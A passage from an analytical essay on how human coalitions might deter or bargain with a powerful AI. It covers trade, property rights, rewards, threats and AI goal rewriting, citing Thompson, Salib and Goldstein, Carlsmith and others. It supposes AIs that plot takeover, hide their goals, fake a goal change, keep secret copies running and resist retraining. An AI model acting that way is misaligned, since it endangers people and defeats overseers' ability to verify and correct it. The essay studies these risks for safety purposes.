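All three cases, like the proposal for contract rights, depend on people continuing to produce something the AI wants. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, defends this assumption with the economic principle of comparative advantage, which explains how trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the AI can either do research worth 1,000 or make wire worth 10, while a person can make wire worth 1. If the AI spends an hour making wire, it gives up research worth 1,000. It gains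 by paying a person anything less than that to make the same wire in ten hours.

The principle compares trading with people and leaving them alone. A powerful AI could instead take the land and electricity that people use. If taxing people gets the AI 40 tonnes of steel a year, but machines running on the same resources would produce 60, the AI gets more steel by replacing the people. In Thompson's model, the AI's patience protects people because plunder makes later years worse for the AI. If plunder makes later years better, a patient AI has even more reason to replace them.

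Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might have no interest in what people own, but suggests that people could still pay it to reduce harms it causes, such as pollution. That would require people to have something the AI wanted, and by assumption they don't.

Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AIs of moderate power, which might win a war but would run a real risk of losing it. They think this category is wide and that people may have something to trade for longer than many expect. But an agreement that lasts only while people are useful to the AI gives the coalition time, not permanent protection. An AI that expects to stop needing people has reason to plan for what comes afterwards.

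Trading with the AI could itself make an attack more attractive to it. An AI with property rights can legally buy chips, mills and shares in power stations. If trade is worth 6,000 to it and a surprise attack 5,000, it keeps the peace. If it then uses its earnings to raise the value of an attack to 7,000, it attacks, even though each contract benefited both sides. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights are "not a panacea" and consider adding legal duties that apply directly to AIs.

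Their defence of rights bears directly on deterrence, because a court can collect damages or a fine only from an AI that owns something, such as mills or a bank account. Rights raise C, the value of complying, and so widen the gap between complying and losing everything. But they also raise s, the AI's chance of success, to the extent that it can turn what it owns into force. A coalition would therefore want a form of payment that raises C without raising s.

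For the paperclip AI, finished paperclips come close to this. They are what it ultimately wants, and it could do little with them in a fight except melt them down. The coalition could keep each year's payment in a guarded warehouse, where the AI could count the paperclips but not use them. As the stock grew, the coalition would also have more paperclips it could threaten to destroy.

### Rewards, and a reservation about threats

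Most real AIs would be harder to reward. In a 2025 essay on controlling the options open to an AI, Carlsmith considers how developers could reward cooperation when they don't know their AI's goals. The aim is to make the AI's best peaceful option better than its best rogue one, but he sees several obstacles.

An AI that hides its goal can't easily say what it would want in return for cooperating. Developers might promise to keep a copy of it, work out what it wanted once they had better tools for reading an AI's motives, and reward it then. Rewards also have to encourage the right behaviour. Legal protections would give AIs a reason to keep the peace even if they covered every AI, including those secretly plotting, because an AI that overthrew the legal order would get little from them. Developers could also offer a narrower reward to an AI that reported its own misconduct or another AI's,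 as long as the report contained evidence they could check.

The AI must also believe the offer. Developers control how they treat an AI on their own computers, so they can usually keep short-term promises, but researchers have already made false offers to AIs in experiments. Carlsmith suggests reserving a communication channel in which nobody ever lies to the AI. He expects a very capable AI to be good at telling whether a promise is true, which helps people who mean to keep theirs.

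The size of the reward needed depends on what the AI values. Suppose an AI has 1% of all resources, and the coalition gives it another 3%. If its goal is linear in resources, the value of complying rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If it values resources by their square root, the value rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the AI now needs a 20% chance of success for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile. Rewards therefore work best on AIs that small amounts can largely satisfy. Other AIs planning a takeover might also make offers, and people would then have to outbid them.

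Carlsmith is most hopeful about rewarding AIs that aren't yet superintelligent, because a dominant AI could take the reward, and everything else, for itself. He also warns that giving an AI resources or freedom can undo other safety measures, a problem that property rights also create.

He leaves threats out of his strategy. By a threat he means an action that people would take only, or mainly, because the AI doesn't want it. Wrecking an AI's mills purely to frighten other AIs would be a threat, but switching off an AI to stop an attack would not. His moral reason is that advanced AIs may be beings whose interests count, and that people will have created them and shaped their motives without giving them a way to leave. He finds it especially disturbing to threaten such a being. If people do punish AIs, he thinks they should at least observe the limits they accept for human offenders, such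 as proportion and humane treatment.

Carlsmith's practical reason applies even if the AI feels nothing. An agent that threatens another commits itself to making things worse by the other's standards, even if it gains nothing when it does so. He thinks a future in which very powerful agents carry out many such threats is roughly the worst that could happen, and he doesn't want people to be the ones who start it.

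A coalition could accept much of this and still deter the AI. It could retake the steelworks, cut off the electricity the AI was using to attack and confiscate the tools it would need to try again, because the coalition would have reasons to do these things whether or not the AI minded. It would give up destruction meant only to hurt. That would limit how far the coalition could lower L, the value of a failed attempt, so it would have to rely more on raising C.

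### Bargaining over the goal itself

So far the AI has offered only to change its behaviour, and that promise is least reliable when the AI becomes strong enough to break it. The AI could offer something more lasting. Reay, who worked out when his Clippy should cooperate with nine rivals, also describes an AI that accepts a restriction to survive.

A coalition can restrict what an AI does without changing its goal. Suppose the coalition is about to disarm the paperclip AI, which has a 10% chance of fighting its way to 500 million paperclips and will otherwise make none. Fighting would then yield 50 million paperclips on average, so the AI should accept any restrictions that let it make more than that. For example, if it could make 60 million with only one mill and chips that the coalition can switch off, it should agree to those limits. It would still want to make as many paperclips as possible,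 and would remove the restrictions if it could.

In a 2020 paper, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argue that an AI might change its own utility function because the change would help it bargain, make promises and threats, or resist blackmail. For this to work, other agents would have to be able to see at least part of its utility function. They think this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because an AI's intelligence would affect how it rewrote its goal. They suggest that under strong competition, AIs that began with different goals might end up with nearly the same one.

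The paperclip AI could use this method to make a concession, rewriting itself to still want paperclips but to count taking other people's steel as worse than making none. If the coalition then let it run its mills in peace and it expected to make 90 million paperclips, the change would be a good one by the standards of its old goal. The coalition would also get a protection that no treaty could give it, because the rewritten AI wouldn't want to seize the steelworks even if it were certain it could. A later shift in power would therefore matter much less.

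An AI with a fixed goal would, by definition, refuse to change it. But an observer could easily mistake an AI that would sometimes agree for one that never would. Omohundro's argument that an AI will protect its goal doesn't apply when changing the goal would produce more paperclips. An AI that had resisted every attempt to retrain it might therefore offer to retrain itself if this was the only way to save its mills. The coalition can't know in advance which kind of AI it faces, so it loses little by asking the AI to change its goal.

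The greater difficulty is checking that the change is real. An AI that only pretended to have a new goal would get the same 90 million paperclips while it waited for a better chance, and people can't yet read an AI's goals reliably enough to tell the difference. Copies make the problem worse, because the paperclip AI could let the coalition inspect a version of itself that had changed while the original kept running on a computer the coalition had never found.
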